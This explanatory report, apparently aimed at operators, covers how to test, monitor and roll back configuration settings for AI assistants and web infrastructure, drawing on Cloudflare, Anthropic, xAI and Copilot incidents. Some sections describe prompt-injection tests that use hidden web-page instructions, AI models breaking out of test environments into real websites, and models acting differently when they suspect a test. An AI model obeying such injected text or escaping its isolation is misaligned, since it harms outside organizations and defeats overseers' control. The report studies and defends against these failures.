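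Sharma and colleagues measured both errors for five research and commercial permission tools. They used AgentDojo, a benchmark with 97 ordinary tasks such as adjusting a rent payment after reading the landlord's notice. For each task, they generated unnecessary calls, such as a payment to an unknown account, and recorded whether each tool would have allowed them. The table gives the results with Claude Sonnet 5 making or writing the permission decisions.

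| Permission tool | Unneeded calls allowed, weighted by harm | Change in tasks completed (percentage points) |
|---|---|---|
| Permission Assistant | 8.1% | −11.3 |
| CaMeL | 9.0% | −21.6 |
| Progent | 10.3% | 0.0 |
| AC4A | 11.1% | −35.1 |
| Claude Code's Auto mode | 30.1% | −3.4 |

The uncertainty intervals of the first four overlap, so the test doesn't show which of them is tightest. It does show that similarly tight systems can lose very different numbers of tasks, since AC4A lost about a third and Progent lost none. Sharma is also an author of AC4A, so favoritism can't explain the result. Auto mode isn't fully comparable, because the test could score it only on the calls its model made.

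A simple list of permitted tool names allowed 35.5% of the unneeded calls, more than any of the five. It allowed every call the tasks required, but it accepted any account, file or recipient. For the help-desk assistant, such a list might include the rule "may use the e-mail tool". A much tighter rule is "may address drafts only to the technicians' mailbox".

A task may also have more than one smallest set of permissions. MiniScope, another research tool, calculates a minimal set for a task, but *Incomparable Minima in Agent Tool Authorization* (2026) points out that MiniScope's developers don't discuss whether the best solution is unique. If either of two sets is enough for the task and neither contains the other, a person has to decide which set the company would rather expose.

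### Changing one setting at a time

Operators can't use permission analysis to predict how a model will respond to a reworded instruction. The usual way to find out is ablation, as when Anthropic removed lines from Claude Code's system prompt one by one. Ablation takes little effort, and the results are easy to interpret because only one thing differs between the two runs.

*Aletheia* (2026) applies the same idea to coding agents' permissions. It removes one permission and reruns the tests. If they still pass, the permission wasn't necessary for that task. However, permissions can overlap. If an agent may read a whole folder, removing its permission to read one file in that folder doesn't change what it can access, so the test doesn't show whether the agent needs the file. Aletheia therefore accepts a result only if the agent's total access has shrunk.

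Overlap is an example of an interaction, in which the effect of one setting depends on another. A factorial design detects interactions by testing every combination. Three on/off settings give 2³ = 8 configurations.

In the invented results below, each test attack is a web page with hidden instructions for the help-desk assistant to send a confidential file to a stranger. The three settings are whether the assistant can read the whole company drive, whether it can access the web, and whether it can send e-mail without an employee's approval.

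| Whole drive | Web access | Sends without approval | Successful attacks |
|---|---|---|---|
| No | No | No | 0% |
| Yes | No | No | 0% |
| No | Yes | No | 0% |
| No | No | Yes | 0% |
| Yes | Yes | No | 20% |
| Yes | No | Yes | 0% |
| No | Yes | Yes | 0% |
| Yes | Yes | Yes | 32% |

A team that starts from the current configuration and changes one setting at a time sees only the first four rows and would conclude that all three changes are safe. The interaction between drive access and web access is the effect of both together minus the effect of each alone, or 20 − 0 − 0 = 20 percentage points. The team could have predicted every zero in the table from the arrows, since one end of the path is missing each time, but not the 20% or the 32%, which depend on how often the model obeys the hidden instructions.

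In *Understanding Tool-Augmented Agents for Lean Formalization*, Zhang, Gallardo and colleagues (2026) found a large interaction between two of an agent's tools. The agent translated 400 mathematical statements into Lean, a language in which a computer can check mathematics. They tested all eight combinations of three tools: a specialized translation model, a search tool for definitions, and feedback from Lean's compiler. With the translation model on, adding search raised the share of faithful translations from 24.5% to 36.0% without compiler feedback, but only from 58.8% to 60.5% with it.

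In an ablation that began with all three tools, removing search would have lowered the score by less than two points, a difference that chance could explain. Someone might then remove search as useless. If the compiler connection later failed, the agent would do considerably worse than if it still had search.

Testing every combination of the assistant's 12 settings would take 4,096 tests, even with only two values per setting, because each added setting doubles the number. *Auto-Configuring Scientific Simulators with Lightweight Coding-Agent Adapters* (2026) describes a smaller plan for four components. It tests 8 of the 16 combinations, chosen to keep each component's average effect separate from the interactions between pairs. The plan can't fully separate those interactions from one another, so a suspicious result needs a follow-up test.

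Interactions between settings are not always important. In *More Is Not Always Better*, Liu (2026) tested all 32 combinations of five agent components, such as planning and memory, on questions that require several facts. A formula that added up the components' separate effects predicted unseen configurations better than one with a term for every pair of components (cross-validated *R*² of 0.87 versus 0.75). The pairwise formula was at a disadvantage with only 32 results to fit, but the additive one still predicted well.

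Liu's other results show why a team should repeat such tests after changing the model. Asking a tool-using agent to reflect on its work after each step lowered its score from 0.28 to 0.21 when it was built on Llama-3.1-8B, but raised it from 0.37 to 0.44 with the much larger Llama-3.1-70B. Across ten repetitions, the drop persisted but was smaller on average. The rise comes from a single run.

For most operators, it makes sense to test settings near the bottom of the ranking one at a time and keep factorial tests for the few settings that the permission drawing connects or that act on the same part of a request.

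### How many requests a test needs

Suppose the assistant refuses 95% of harmful test requests, and the team wants to know whether web access lowers this to 90%. That would double the share of harmful requests it answers, from 5% to 10%. The usual formula for the number of requests per configuration is

*n* = (1.96 + 0.84)² × [*p*₁(1 − *p*₁) + *p*₂(1 − *p*₂)] / (*p*₁ − *p*₂)²,

where *p*₁ and *p*₂ are the two refusal rates. The 1.96 limits the risk of a false alarm to 5%, and the 0.84 gives an 80% chance of detecting the drop if it is real. With 0.95 and 0.90, the result is about 432 requests for each configuration. They have to be different requests, because asking 43 questions ten times each gives much less information about questions in general.

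To measure the average effects of three settings, a factorial test needs half as many requests as changing one setting at a time. Changing one at a time takes a baseline and three changed configurations, or 4 × 432 = 1,728 requests. The factorial test runs all eight combinations with 108 requests each, or 864 in total, and each setting is still on for 432 requests and off for 432. Detecting an interaction of five points takes roughly four times as many requests as the 864.

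Testing many settings also produces false alarms. If the team tests 12 settings that have no effect, each at the 5% level, the chance of at least one apparent effect is 1 − 0.95¹² = 46%. The team can reduce this risk simply by rerunning the test for any setting that seems to matter.

### Failures too rare to sample

Much larger tests would be needed to detect failures as rare as the break-ins that Anthropic disclosed in July, which occurred in 6 of 141,006 runs. The earlier formula for the steps of a run, 1 − (1 − *p*)ⁿ, also works for separate runs. With *p* = 6/141,006, a test would need about 70,000 runs to have a 95% chance of showing at least one failure. A test with 432 runs would have less than a 2% chance.

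Seeing one failure also takes far fewer runs than measuring a change in the failure rate. By the formula above, a team would need about 550,000 runs of each configuration to detect a doubling of this rate. Even if the 432 runs contain no failures, the true rate could be as high as about 0.7% (three divided by the number of runs, a common rule of thumb). At that rate, an assistant that answers 1,000 requests a day would fail about seven times a day.

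The figure of 70,000 is rough because four of the six runs came from the same exercise, so they weren't independent. Counting the three separate incidents instead gives about 141,000 runs. The average also hides large differences between exercises. Anthropic reports that in two of the three incidents, the model had trouble reaching its intended target before it turned to a real one. A tester who made targets unreachable might have seen the problem in far fewer runs.

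Checking the network directly would have taken even less effort. A single attempt to open an outside web page from one of the test machines could have revealed the open connection. Anthropic lists checking all internet access paths before a test among the measures that could have prevented the incidents. For rare and serious failures, operators therefore need to analyze what the system is able to do, in addition to sampling its behavior.

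### Tests and real use

Test requests may differ from the ones employees send, which can include typos, pasted error messages and changes of subject halfway through. The IT team can reduce the difference by testing with past questions, after removing personal details. But employees wrote those questions for the old assistant, and they may ask for other things once it can search the web.

A model may also behave differently when it suspects it is being tested. Anthropic's models did more harm because they mistook real systems for an exercise, and Anthropic notes that such exercises often include realistic details. The same suspicion could instead make a model more careful. A team can't tell from a low failure rate alone whether either effect influenced the test.

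Permission analysis avoids this problem because it doesn't depend on what the model believes. But people draw the arrows, and they can leave out connections they don't know about. The ranking has the same weakness, because people can't score a result they haven't thought of.

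## How can operators notice that a setting has changed or failed?

Tests before a change can't catch every fault, so operators also need ways to notice faults in the running system. In the incidents described above, faults went unnoticed or uncorrected for between a few minutes and eleven months.

| Setting | Start | First signal | Correction | Who noticed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cloudflare: database permission | 18 November 2025, 11:05 UTC | First errors at 11:28, automated alert at 11:31 | Faulty files stopped at 14:24, working file in place at 14:30 | An automated test |
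| Grok: system prompt | 14 May 2025, about 3:15 a.m. Pacific time | Strange public replies that day | Within hours | Users and journalists |
| Claude Code: length limits | 16 April 2026 | A broader set of tests | 20 April | Anthropic, while investigating complaints |
| Claude Code: deleted reasoning | 26 March 2026 | Complaints | 10 April | Users |
| Claude Code: reasoning effort | 4 March 2026 | Complaints soon afterwards | 7 April | Users |
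| Copilot: confidential labels | Unknown | Customers' reports on 21 January 2026 | Repair spreading by 10 February | Customers |
| Anthropic: test network | By April 2026 (a break-in found later dates from January) | OpenAI's disclosure on 21 July | Tests stopped on 23 July | Anthropic, after OpenAI's disclosure |
| Anthropic: biological-weapons filters | May 2025 | Not published | April 2026 | Not published |

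Cloudflare's alert came quickly because its newer proxy crashed and showed visitors error pages, which software can easily count. ThousandEyes' *Cloudflare Outage Analysis* (2025) reports that the monitoring company's probes also detected failures from about 11:30. When another configuration change caused an outage on 5 December 2025, Cloudflare resolved it in about 25 minutes.

In the cases that operators were slow to detect, nothing crashed. Claude Code kept writing code, Copilot kept writing summaries, and the fault often affected only part of the traffic. Operators usually first learned of the fault from users or from news of a problem at another company. Grok's faulty prompt also produced no error message, but Grok's replies were public and so bizarre that people noticed within hours.

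A fault that is obvious in one system can go unnoticed in another. During the outage, Cloudflare's e-mail product also became temporarily worse at detecting spam. If all customers had still been using the older proxy, which returned wrong bot scores instead of crashing, the first sign might well have been complaints from websites that were blocking real visitors.

Finding the cause can take much longer than noticing the fault. Cloudflare's alert came 26 minutes after the permission change, but its engineers first investigated a storage service that was showing symptoms. They took almost three hours to stop the faulty files. A list of recent configuration changes would probably have narrowed the search.

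These eight cases can't show how long detection usually takes. A company that catches a bad setting within minutes, before it does any harm, has little reason to publish an account of it.

### Comparing running settings with an approved copy

Configuration drift is a difference between the settings a system is supposed to have and those it is running with. A program can look for such differences automatically. For the help-desk assistant, it could work like this:

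1. The IT team stores the approved value of each of the 12 settings, including a list of the accounts that may skip the filter.
2. Every hour, the program asks the live services for their current values. It doesn't rely on the configuration file, because a service may have loaded an older file or ignored a line in it.
3. The program compares each value with the approved one. For a long text such as the system prompt, it can compare hashes, which are short codes computed from the text. Changing a single character produces a different hash.
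4. If a value differs, the program alerts the person responsible for the setting and records the time.

A daily check would take 12 hours on average to find a change made at a random time. It could also miss a change that someone reversed the same day, as happened with Grok's prompt. If xAI's account of that incident is accurate, an hourly check would have caught the edit by about 4:15 a.m., provided that the person who made it couldn't also change the approved copy.

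The check would have missed most of the other faults in the table, including Cloudflare's permission, Claude Code's effort level and length limits, and Copilot's labels, because the live values matched the approved ones. The flag that turned off Anthropic's filters also worked as configured, so only a list of the traffic meant to carry it would have shown that contractors' traffic carried it too.

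A stricter version of the check prevents a system from starting with the wrong values. After the break-ins during its security tests, Anthropic said it was building controls to keep employees from accidentally running agents with weaker safeguards.

### Sending a known test through the whole system

To find out whether a setting works, someone has to send a request whose correct result they already know and see what happens.

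Office 365 for IT Pros' *Code Error Allowed Copilot Chat to Expose Confidential Information* (2026) describes a simple test of this kind. The author sent a message labelled "Confidential" about an invented "Project Bunny", then asked Copilot about the project. Copilot replied that it had found an internal reference but couldn't disclose the content. Microsoft's fix had already reached the author's system, so the test confirmed only that the label worked there after the fix.

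The same test would probably have revealed the fault before the repair, because the message was in the "sent" folder. A labelled message in the inbox would not have revealed it, since the fault affected only sent messages and drafts. A regular test therefore needs a labelled message in every folder. The author notes that confidential messages routinely end up in the "sent" folder, so Microsoft could easily have tested this before release.

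An output filter needs a test with two parts, because it has to block the answer and also record that it did so. The IT team could proceed as follows:

1. Choose a sentence that the filter should block.
2. Ask the assistant to repeat it, using an ordinary employee's account.
3. Check whether the sentence arrives.
4. Check whether the filter's log has a new entry.
5. Repeat the test with a harmless sentence, which should arrive. A filter that blocks everything would pass the first four steps.

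| | New entry in the log | No entry in the log |
|---|---|---|
| Sentence doesn't arrive | The filter works | Logging has failed, or the model refused by itself |
| Sentence arrives | The filter records but doesn't block | The filter isn't checking this traffic |

If the model refuses to repeat the sentence, the sentence never reaches the filter. A refusal looks much like a blocked answer to an employee, so the log entry is the only proof that the filter acted. The team may need to try milder sentences until the model repeats one.

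A test from a contractor's account would have revealed the filter fault on the first day of Anthropic's eleven-month gap. The fault depended on the type of account, so a test from a paying customer's account would have missed it. The team should therefore repeat the test for every type of account and every route into the system.

One test a day is enough to catch a filter that has stopped completely, but not one that fails occasionally. If the filter misses 10% of requests because one of ten servers has the wrong setting, a single test passes nine times out of ten. Twenty tests would have about an 88% chance (1 − 0.9²⁰) of catching the fault.

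### Counting by user group

Some faults appear only in real use, so the team should also track measures of the assistant's behavior, such as the refusal rate, the number of calls to each tool, and the number of filter flags. For each one, the team works out the usual range from a few weeks of normal traffic and sets an alert for values outside it.

An overall count can hide a serious fault that affects few people. Suppose 5% of the assistant's sessions normally fail, and a bad setting raises this to 50% in 2% of sessions. The overall failure rate becomes

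0.98 × 5% + 0.02 × 50% = 5.9%.

With 1,000 sessions a day, failures rise from about 50 to 59. Chance alone would make the daily number vary between roughly 37 and 63, so 59 looks ordinary. In the affected group, which has 20 sessions a day, failures rise from one to ten, and anyone who looked at that group separately would notice at once.

The team therefore has to count separately for each department, account type, model version and software release. The most useful division isn't always obvious in advance. The error that deleted Claude's reasoning began only after a session had been idle for more than an hour, so counts by department or country would have diluted it too.

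Anthropic says its three changes to Claude Code affected different parts of the traffic at different times, and together looked like a broad, inconsistent decline. The company began investigating complaints in early March but at first struggled to distinguish them from normal variation in feedback. Its tests didn't initially reproduce the problems. Many staff used a different build from the public one, and two unrelated changes hid the deletion error during testing. Anthropic now wants more staff to use the public version, which would make them more likely to run into the same faults as customers.

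Even a fault that affects far more than 2% of requests can go unnoticed. *Token-Efficient Change Detection in LLM APIs* (Chauvin, Lalanne et al., 2026) cites a set of infrastructure bugs at Anthropic in 2025 that went undetected for weeks, although they affected 16% of Claude Sonnet 4 requests at their peak.

### When a busy channel reports nothing

An empty filter log can mean that the filter has stopped working or that it had nothing to catch, and the usual number of flags helps operators tell which. If flags arrive independently and average *m* in a given period, the chance that a working filter flags nothing in that period is e⁻ᵐ. A filter that averages 12 flags a day would have an empty day about once in 160,000 days. One that averages three a week would have an empty week about once in 20 weeks, so an empty week isn't worth an alarm.

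In practice, flags tend to cluster, for example when one person keeps trying to get around the filter, so days with no flags are more common than the formula suggests. Even so, a sudden drop to zero flags on a busy channel should raise an alarm, just as a sudden jump does.

According to The Next Web's figures, the later review flagged 440 high-risk transcripts on Anthropic's contractor platforms, excluding those from Anthropic's own teams. That is about 40 a month. Even if the classifiers would have caught only a tenth of these, a month with no classifier flags would have been unlikely.

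But the platforms had reported nothing from the start, so operators had no normal rate to compare against. In such cases, operators have to estimate the expected number from similar traffic elsewhere. A safer rule is to open a new channel only after a test message has produced a flag in the log.

Companies also treat a lack of alarms as evidence that their models behave well. According to thezvi, Anthropic argued in its August Risk Report that it automatically monitors its stored transcripts and would notice if its models were badly misbehaving. He objects that Anthropic hadn't noticed models breaking into real websites until OpenAI's disclosure prompted a search.

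The objection is strong, because the evidence was already in the transcripts. Anthropic began its search on 23 July and by the next day had found all three incidents that it first disclosed. Recording the runs had not helped while nobody was looking for break-ins. The two victim organizations that Anthropic had reached by the end of July hadn't noticed either. PyPI's security systems removed the malicious package after about an hour, but this didn't lead Anthropic to the fault.

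Anthropic has since extended its review of stored transcripts to most of its internal use of advanced agents. The review can cover only agents whose activity is logged, and thezvi notes that the August report includes a case of unmonitored agents with access to sensitive resources.

### Comparing a model's answers over time

An operator can't read the settings of a vendor's model, but it can test whether the model's answers have changed. The difficulty is that a model often gives different answers to the same question even when nothing has changed. Gao, Liang and Guestrin (2024), in *Model Equality Testing*, proposed a statistical test that allows for this variation:

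1. Choose about 25 prompts and collect ten answers to each while the system is known to be working.
2. Later, collect another ten answers to each prompt.
3. For every pair of answers to the same prompt, count the positions at which both have the same token.
4. Calculate the average for pairs of old answers, pairs of new answers, and pairs with one of each. The difference between the two sets is *D* = old + new − 2 × mixed.
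5. Shuffle the old and new answers together many times, split them at random, and recalculate *D*. If fewer than 5% of the random splits give a *D* as large as the real one, report a change.

Suppose two old answers share 20 tokens on average, two new answers also share 20, and an old and a new answer share 17. Then *D* = 20 + 20 − (2 × 17) = 6. If the model hadn't changed, an old and a new answer would also share about 20 tokens, and *D* would be close to zero.

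In simulations, the test had a median detection rate of 77.4% across several kinds of change, including watermarking the output and quantization (storing a model's weights less precisely to save computing power). Gao and colleagues applied the test to commercial hosts of Meta's Llama models in the summer of 2024, at a cost of less than a dollar per audit, and found that 11 of 31 services differed from the weights Meta had published.

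*Are You Getting What You Pay For?* (2025) later found that the test detected changes to smaller models less than 20% of the time, and usually about 5%, which is no better than raising alarms at random. The distance between two copies of the same model could also be large when they ran on different serving software, so an alarm may mean only that the host has updated its software. An operator might still want to know that, since faulty serving software broke most of Kimi K2's tool calls.

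Newer methods get more information from each request. *Log Probability Tracking of LLM APIs* (Chauvin, Le Merrer and colleagues, 2025) uses the probabilities that some services return for the most likely next tokens. The method sends the single letter "x", asks for one token, and compares the average probabilities from earlier and later requests. These probabilities fluctuate slightly even when the model hasn't changed, partly because the service processes requests in batches, so the method randomly shuffles the earlier and later results to judge whether a difference is real.

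The team tested the method on 290 slightly altered versions of five open models. It measured performance by AUC, the probability that a method gives a changed model a higher score than an unchanged one, which is 0.5 for guessing and 1 for a perfect method. Tracking probabilities scored 0.915, compared with 0.670 for Model Equality Testing. At GPT-4.1's prices, a year of hourly sampling would cost $0.14, compared with $146 for the older test. The team designed the benchmark around very small changes, some only a single training step, so the older test would probably score higher than 0.670 on changes that users notice.

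The main limitation is that only 23% of the working services on OpenRouter, a gateway to many hosts, returned the probabilities. The 2026 paper by Chauvin and colleagues avoids this problem by using sensitive inputs, which are prompts for which two tokens are almost equally likely to come first. At a temperature of zero, a model normally gives the same first token every time. If two tokens are nearly tied, tiny numerical differences decide between them, so repeating the request produces both. Almost any change to the model breaks the tie, and one of the tokens stops appearing.

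The team finds such prompts by sending short random inputs three times each and keeping those that produce more than one answer. It found at least one such prompt for 78% of 131 services. In a benchmark with nine models, the method reached an AUC of 0.9 for $2.20 a year, while a version of Model Equality Testing reached 0.61 at the same price.

These methods need strict alarm rules. In a four-month trial, the 2025 method checked 189 services every hour, or about 4,500 checks a day. At the usual 5% significance level, that would produce more than 200 false alarms daily. The team therefore reported a change only when the difference was at least 12 standard deviations above its recent average and above a fixed minimum, which left 37 suspected changes. Two hosts declined to discuss details and two others didn't reply, so nobody outside the companies knows how many were real.

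Sensitive inputs have a similar problem. If two tokens are equally likely, three requests will all return the same token a quarter of the time, even if nothing has changed. In a 23-day trial on 53 services, the team combined several prompts, counted a change only if it lasted at least four days, and found eight changes. Together AI, one of the hosts, confirmed in its public changelog that it had redirected requests for one Mistral model to an entirely different model. Confirming a real change under this rule takes at least four days, which is too slow for an incident like Grok's.

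None of these tests would have revealed the faults in Copilot's labels, Anthropic's network or its filters, because a one-letter prompt doesn't involve any of them. A test of Anthropic's API during the Claude Code complaints would have correctly shown no change, and that result would have directed the search towards the software around the model.

### False alarms and stored conversations

Tracking more measures produces more false alarms. If the IT team tracks three measures for each of 50 groups, it makes 150 comparisons a day. If healthy measures exceed their limits 5% of the time, the team will get seven or eight false alarms a day and will probably soon stop reading them. Raising the limits so that healthy measures exceed them only 0.1% of the time would reduce false alarms to about one a week, but the team would miss smaller faults. The more sensitive limits make sense for the few settings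 that could do the most harm.

Monitoring can also slow a system down. During Cloudflare's November outage, debugging tools added details to each error, which used so much processing power that response times rose.

The privacy risk comes mainly from storing conversations. Employees may type passwords, health problems or complaints about colleagues into a help-desk chat, and an intruder or a curious administrator could read these in a full log. Most of the checks described above need much less data. For each request, the team could store the time, the user group, the model version, the tools called and whether the filter acted. Counts from these records could have revealed Anthropic's filter gap without storing any conversation text.

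Investigating a fault afterwards requires the conversations themselves. Anthropic could check eleven months of contractors' conversations for misuse only because it still had them. If it had deleted them after 30 days, the review would have covered only about the last month. An operator that keeps counts for a year but deletes conversations after 30 days needs to notice a fault within 30 days of its start, or it will begin losing the earliest evidence.

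Counts can also expose individuals if the groups are very small. If a department has three employees and one is on leave, a rise in blocked answers must have come from one or both of the others. The team can protect them by combining the counts for small departments, but a fault that affects only one department is then harder to see.

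## How should changes to high-impact settings be reviewed?

Reviewing a change beforehand can keep a bad setting from going live, while monitoring can catch it only afterward. But review takes time, and reviewers miss things. Anthropic, Cloudflare and xAI all promised stricter controls after the incidents described earlier, and Cloudflare and xAI each had another serious failure within two months. Operators therefore also need to limit how far an approved mistake can spread and how much it can break.

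### From proposal to rollback

For a setting near the top of its ranking, an operator could use a procedure like this:

1. The person who wants the change writes down the current value, the new value and the reason.
2. They predict the effect as a number and name anything that might get worse.
3. Someone else, who knows what the setting connects to, approves or rejects the change.
4. The team runs tests that suit the setting. For a permission, it checks what the change makes reachable. For a filter threshold, it uses harmful and harmless examples. For a system prompt, it sends typical requests to every model that will read the prompt.
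5. The team releases the change to a small share of traffic and then to larger shares (a staged rollout).
6. At each stage, it waits long enough for slow faults to appear.
7. If a measure crosses a limit set in advance, software or a named person restores the last value known to work (a rollback).
8. Any exemption from a safeguard ends on a fixed date unless someone renews it.

Teams need to set limits in advance because once they have released a change, they can find reasons to keep it. For example, after Anthropic lowered Claude Code's default reasoning effort, it kept the new default for almost five weeks despite complaints. Deciding beforehand how many complaints would trigger a reversal might have led it to switch back sooner.

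How long a trial needs to run depends on the fault. Claude Code began repeatedly deleting old reasoning only after a session had been idle for more than an hour, so a one-hour trial on new sessions could not have revealed the problem.

Cloudflare's *Code Orange* (2025) describes how the company released software in stages before its outages. Each team chose measures of success and failure, planned the stages, and specified what to do if a stage failed. Releases went to Cloudflare's own employees first, then to growing shares of customers, starting with those on the free plan. The system could reverse a bad release automatically. Cloudflare didn't apply this procedure to configuration changes, which could reach most of its servers within seconds.

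### Web access for the help-desk assistant

Suppose the IT team wants to turn on web access because the assistant can't answer questions about faults that software vendors have just announced. The assistant handles 1,000 sessions a day and fails in 5% of them, and a fifth of the failures are of this kind. (These numbers are invented.)

The approver, who is on the security team, rejects access to the whole web because it would give attackers more ways in. The IT team instead proposes letting the assistant open only three vendors' documentation sites. The team leaves out the vendors' public forums because anyone can post hidden instructions there. It also turns on the shield against indirect attacks a week before allowing access to the sites, so that it can tell the effects of the two changes apart.

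| Step | Entry in the record |
|---|---|
| Change | Web access from "off" to three documentation sites |
| Predicted effect | Failed sessions fall from 5% to 4%; refusals of harmful requests fall by at most two points |
| Tests | Try to open a site that isn't on the list; compare ordinary and harmful requests with access off and on; include pages with hidden instructions |
| Rollout | IT staff for two days, one department (100 sessions a day) for a working week, then everyone |
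| Stop conditions | Any connection to another site; 12 or more failed sessions a day in the department, where five are normal |
| Rollback | Set web access to "off"; find and check e-mail drafts based on web pages |
| Expiry | The test account's exemption from the output filter ends after 14 days |

The IT staff should use their ordinary accounts in the first stage, because the test account skips the filter and its log. They should also practice the rollback before the release, because turning off web access takes seconds but doesn't remove a misleading draft that an employee could still send.

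The week in one department covers about 500 sessions. A fault that affects one session in 200 has a 92% chance of appearing at least once in that time. For a fault that affects one in 5,000, the chance is about 10%, so the rollout can't replace the analysis of what the assistant can reach. A week is also too short to confirm the predicted benefit. Distinguishing a 4% failure rate from a 5% rate would take almost 7,000 sessions with each setting, so the team would have to judge the benefit after the full release.

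An expiry date forces somebody to justify an exemption again. If Anthropic's filter flag had expired every 90 days, it would have come up for renewal about three times during the eleven-month gap. That would have helped only if the person renewing it had checked which traffic carried the flag. An exemption that a team still needs can also expire at a bad moment, so a warning a week before would help.

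### Separate switches and checked files

That flag turned off both blocking and logging. With separate switches, logging could have continued while blocking was off. This would take more computing power, because the classifier has to keep running for exempt traffic. The operator would also have to protect a record of sensitive requests, and somebody could set the extra switch wrongly. For most operators, these drawbacks are small compared with months of not knowing that a filter is off. The Next Web reports that Anthropic disclosed such failures partly to prompt other developers to look for the same gaps, and that no rival has published anything comparable.

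Software should also check configuration files that other software generates. After the November outage, Cloudflare said it would check its own generated files as strictly as files from users. For the bot-detection file, a program could reject any version that lists a feature twice, contains more than 200 features, or is much larger than the last one. The faulty file would have failed all three checks. A limit on growth will sometimes reject a legitimate change, which someone then has to approve by hand. Checks like these won't catch a file with the right length and format but the wrong contents.

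Empty values need particular care. *Cloudflare outage on February 20, 2026* (Tuber and Trumic, 2026) describes a cleanup program that was supposed to remove only the customer address blocks waiting for deletion. Its query to the database left the value of the "pending delete" option blank. The database software treated the blank as a missing option and returned every address block, and the program started deleting them. The help-desk assistant could have the same problem with its list of readable folders. If the list is blank because a file failed to load, the assistant should search no folders instead of the whole drive.

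### Failing closed, open or stale

When a safeguard breaks, the system can stop (fail closed) or carry on without it (fail open). When a new configuration is unreadable, the system can also keep using the last one that worked, which Cloudflare calls "fail stale".

Suppose an outage disables the help-desk assistant's output filter for one hour of an eight-hour day, affecting about 125 sessions. If the assistant fails closed, 125 employees have to call a technician, whereas failing open gives them 125 unchecked answers. If one answer in 1,000 is harmful, there is about a 12% chance that at least one of the 125 is, and it would probably be something like a rude remark. Failing open and logging the answers is reasonable here. It would be a bad choice for a filter that blocks help with biological weapons, because a single harmful answer could do far more damage than an hour's outage.

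An attacker who can crash a filter can get past it if it fails open, or shut down the service if it fails closed.

Permissions should usually fail closed. An assistant that can't confirm that it may send an e-mail should leave the message as a draft. Falling back to the last working configuration can be dangerous when someone has just removed a permission, because the old configuration still grants it. If an operator closes a network connection during an attack and the new file fails to load, the connection stays open under the old file.

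Cloudflare's bot detection now uses the old file if the new one is unreadable, and lets traffic through if there is no old file either (Cloudflare, 2026). Some bots will get in, but the websites stay up. In November, the older proxy gave all traffic a score of zero, which was arguably worse than either fallback because customers' rules treated zero as a sign of a bot. A system that fails open should therefore report that it has no score, so that other software doesn't act on a false one.

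### Cloudflare's three outages

Cloudflare's promises had their first test 17 days after the November outage.

| | 18 November 2025 | 5 December 2025 | 20 February 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Change | Database permission | Turning off an internal testing tool | Automating the removal of customers' address blocks |
| How it spread | One faulty file to the whole network | To every server within seconds | One address block after another |
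| What it affected | Most core traffic | Customers with about 28% of web traffic | 25% of the address blocks that customers had brought |
| First impact to stopping the cause | 2 hours 56 minutes | 24 minutes | 50 minutes |
| Stopping the cause to full recovery | 2 hours 42 minutes | 1 minute | 4 hours 17 minutes |

One of the November promises was to add more kill switches, which turn off a feature quickly everywhere. In December, a kill switch caused the outage. According to Cloudflare (2025), engineers were gradually enlarging the memory available for checking requests to protect customers against a newly disclosed weakness in React, a popular tool for building websites. They noticed that an internal testing tool couldn't handle the new size, so they turned it off with the kill switch, following the standard procedure.

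Nobody had used the switch on a rule of that type before. The software correctly skipped the rule, but then looked for the rule's results, found none and crashed. The error had been in the code for years. It affected only the older proxy, whereas in November the newer proxy had crashed. Kill switches are still useful, but each is itself a setting that needs testing on everything it might have to turn off.

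Cloudflare had not finished introducing staged rollouts for configuration when the December outage happened, so the outage doesn't show that staged rollouts fail. It does show the risk of relying on them before they are in place. Cloudflare then stopped all changes to its network until it had better rollback systems.

The February outage came from the improvement program itself. Staff had been removing customers' address blocks by hand, and the faulty cleanup software was meant to replace this risky work. Code review and the first tests focused on customers' actions, and the tests didn't cover the software acting on its own. The test data also wasn't realistic enough to reveal the fault.

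The cleanup program withdrew the address blocks one at a time, which limited the damage to about 1,100 of 4,306 blocks in 50 minutes. Stopping the program didn't restore the withdrawn blocks. Some customers could restore their own connections, but about 300 blocks had lost their settings and needed manual repair. Tuber and Trumic write that Cloudflare will keep snapshots of working configurations and add a circuit breaker to stop any process that makes too many changes too quickly.

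Cloudflare finished the program in spring 2026. Its system, Snapstone, packages a configuration change, releases it in stages and reverses it if the network's health gets worse. The company says the finished work would have prevented the November and December outages. This is plausible, since both changes reached the whole network at once and caused errors that software can count. Cloudflare makes no such claim about February, and it hasn't published a count of the faults that Snapstone has stopped. Its most concrete figure is that one product's release process ran more than 50 times in a week, which shows that staged releases can be frequent but doesn't establish that they are safe.

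### Anthropic's prompts and test environments

After the complaints about Claude Code, Anthropic said it would run a broad set of tests on each model for every change to the system prompt. It had also built tools that make prompt changes easier to review, and told its developers to apply model-specific instructions only to the model they were written for. It promised a waiting period, more tests and a gradual rollout for any change that might make the model less capable.

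The broader tests are the best supported of these measures, because a broader set revealed the 3% drop that several weeks of narrower testing had missed. Testing each model would also have helped, since Anthropic wrote the length limits for Opus 4.7 but they also applied to Sonnet 4.6 and Opus 4.6. A gradual rollout would have been less useful, because a drop of about 3% is hard to see in live use, where nobody scores the answers. Anthropic doesn't appear to have published results showing whether its new controls have caught anything.

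Anthropic's rules for outside evaluators, published in August 2026, address the test environments that models broke out of or found open. By default, an evaluator should block all internet access except the connection to the model, and verify this before every evaluation. The evaluator should then ask the model to look for weaknesses in the isolation and try to escape under close supervision, stopping to report if it succeeds. The evaluator should also confirm that the exercise has a solution, because models look for other routes when a target is offline. During the run, a monitor that knows the permitted scope should end the exercise if the model goes outside it.

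Under the rules, evaluators should also write "You should not access the internet" instead of "You do not have internet access". The instruction still applies if a misconfiguration leaves the network open. The claim of no access would then be false, and a model that believed it might decide that a real website was part of the simulation.

Anthropic's later replays support the wording rule for some models. A note from the operator about the permitted scope stopped Opus 4.7 completely, but a reminder stopped Mythos 5 only some of the time. When a connection is left open by mistake, as in Anthropic's tests, verifying the isolation is a stronger measure because it works whatever the model believes. It would not have helped at AISI, which had deliberately given its models internet access.

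A review of Anthropic's own recent tests found that models had exploited various errors in the isolation settings, though none had led to a break-in to an outside system. Anthropic had relied largely on the environment's configuration for protection, and now adds a classifier that can block an attempted escape before the tool call runs. The classifier can also fail, but a model could reach a stranger's machine only if both the classifier and the network settings failed.

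### xAI's promises before July 2025

After Grok posted about "white genocide" in May 2025, xAI said that someone had circumvented its existing review of prompt changes. IT-Online reports that xAI would publish Grok's system prompts and invite comments on every change, add checks to prevent employees from editing the prompt without review, and set up a round-the-clock team to respond to bad answers that automated systems missed.

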